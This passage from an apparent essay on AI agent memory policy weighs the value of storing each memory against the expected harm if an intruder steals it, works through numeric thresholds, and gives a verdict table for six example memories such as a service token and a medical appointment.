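Deleting the fix becomes the better choice when the chance of theft exceeds 36%, while for the backup note the threshold is only 0.015%. A company rarely knows its real chance of theft, but it only has to judge whether that chance is above or below these thresholds. Few companies could be confident that theirs is below 0.015%. Even if the harm from the backup note were only a tenth as large, the company should delete it at a 1% chance of theft.

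Rewriting an item can also change whether it is worth keeping. If removing host names from the certificate fix cut the added harm to $500, the fix would be worth keeping even if theft were certain.

The rule also handles rare emergencies better than a time limit based on last use. A recovery procedure has an expected value of $5,000 if there is a 5% chance it will be needed and doing without it would then cost $100,000.

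The benefit the rule asks for is hard to estimate for each memory. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) measured how much individual memories helped an agent answer questions, then tried three ways of using those measurements to decide what to delete, but none did better than keeping everything. A memory's value depends on the question, and on LoCoMo only about one question in thirty needs any particular memory, so averaging across questions makes nearly every memory look worthless. Companies should therefore apply the rule to types of memory whose uses they understand, rather than automatically scoring thousands of individual memories.

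That result also means that deletion has to be justified mainly by the harm it prevents. *Causal Memory Policy* favors keeping an item when the evidence is unclear, because the agent can delete it later but can't recover it once deleted. The risk of theft makes the same argument support deletion too, since a company can't take back a stolen memory.

The rule doesn't account for legal limits. Even a large benefit can't justify keeping personal data unlawfully. Alqithami likewise treats privacy as a constraint on which memories an agent may keep. The rule also doesn't account for how the harm from an item depends on what else is in the store. Deleting the backup note achieves little if the weekend rota and an incident summary still reveal the gap.

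### Can an intruder simply find everything again?

An engineer might object that deletion is pointless. An intruder who controls the agent has its permissions and tools, and can look up anything the agent can. AI has made these searches faster, as the attack on the internet provider showed.

The objection assumes that the thief controls a working agent, but often the thief has only its files. The infostealer that took OpenClaw's files copied a folder, and a stolen backup also contains only files. Such a thief can read the backup note but can't ask the agent to check the rota.

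An agent's permissions also shrink over time. If the company removed the agent's access to the payroll system in June, an intruder who takes over the agent in July can't query payroll, but can still read any payroll details the agent saved in May.

Other information can no longer be found in the live systems. A message that an engineer has deleted, or a password that the company replaced on one system but forgot to change on another, may survive only in the agent's notes.

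Finally, every new search gives defenders a chance to notice the intruder. This reply is weaker than the others because it holds only if someone is monitoring the agent and can react within minutes.

The objection does hold for information that the agent can look up at any time without attracting attention. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent is certain to need the map of the billing servers, that looking it up would cost $20 over the period, and that a stolen map would add $10,000 of harm. At a 1% chance of theft, storing the map adds $100 of expected harm, so the agent shouldn't store it. But if nine out of ten thieves controlled the agent and could get the map anyway, storing it would add only $10 of expected harm, and the agent should keep it. With these numbers, deleting the map is worthwhile only if more than 20% of thieves don't control the agent, compared with 1.5%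 for the backup note.

Against an intruder with live access, narrowing the agent's permissions does more than deleting its notes, especially if the agent relies on pointers.

### Verdicts for the six memories

| Memory | Store it? | Time limit | Compartment | Means of erasure | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service account token | No, only a pointer to the vault | Pointer lasts as long as the account | Vault, for approved tasks | Cancel the token, then delete all copies | A thief can use it at once | Incident |
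| Billing server map | No, only a pointer to the inventory | Working copy goes when the task ends | Billing engineers | Delete the copy and its index entry | Looking it up is cheap | Judgment |
| Weekend backup gap | No, report it to the backup team | Report stays open until someone fixes the gap | Backup team's ticket system | Delete the note and restrict records that imply it | Rarely useful and very harmful | Judgment |
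| Medical appointment | Only that the engineer is unavailable | 45 days after the shift | Staff who plan shifts | Delete the entry and everything derived from it | Planning doesn't need the medical reason | Law |
| Certificate fix | Yes, without host names or secrets | Review every 90 days | All IT engineers | Delete it and rebuild any summaries | It recurs and is costly to relearn | Experiment |
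| Claim that an update is safe | Not until the supplier confirms it | 7 days in quarantine | Quarantine that the agent can't search | Delete the claim and its copies, but log the source | Someone may have planted it | Experiment |

The last column shows the main support for each decision about storage. The exact time limits are all judgments, including the 45 days.

The evidence is clearest for the token, because the Okta intruder used a stolen one within half an hour. The evidence for the certificate fix is weaker, because the experiments on saved notes used conversations rather than IT faults.

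Microsoft says an agent should store a sensitive attribute such as health only if the user explicitly provides it. The engineer mentioned her medical appointment, so this rule would let the agent save it, but the legal principle of data minimization wouldn't.

### Who should decide?

The benefits and harms in the rule fall on different people. The employer suffers another outage if the agent forgets the certificate fix, while the engineer is harmed if a thief reads about the medical appointment. The vendor may gain from a large memory without bearing most of either harm. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* describes a "context flywheel", in which users find it harder to leave an agent as it collects more about them.

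Vendors have the most influence through default settings, which apply to everyone who never changes them. OpenAI says its background process makes it easier for ChatGPT to remember things that come up naturally, without an explicit request. Users had requested very few of the memory entries that Dash and colleagues studied.

New America recommends that memories in sensitive categories such as health and finance expire by default unless the user chooses to extend them. It also recommends memory-free modes for health care, law and government services, and separate memory compartments for each user, session and tool. These defaults would protect people who never open the settings, but a time limit on all health information would also delete the record of the peanut allergy. An agent could ask the user before such an entry expires, or ask about allergies whenever it orders food.

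At work, the employer should make most of the decisions about environment knowledge, because it owns the systems and bears the losses from a break-in. It could set maximum retention periods that staff can shorten but not extend. Personal details need different treatment. New America notes that workplace agents raise concerns about employee consent, and an engineer may find it hard to refuse a tool that her manager has chosen. Her employer should therefore keep unnecessary personal details out of the agent's memory without waiting for her to object.

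Letting users control what their own agents remember also does little for people whose details are stored in someone else's agent. Only a rule that the employer or vendor applies to all users would protect them.
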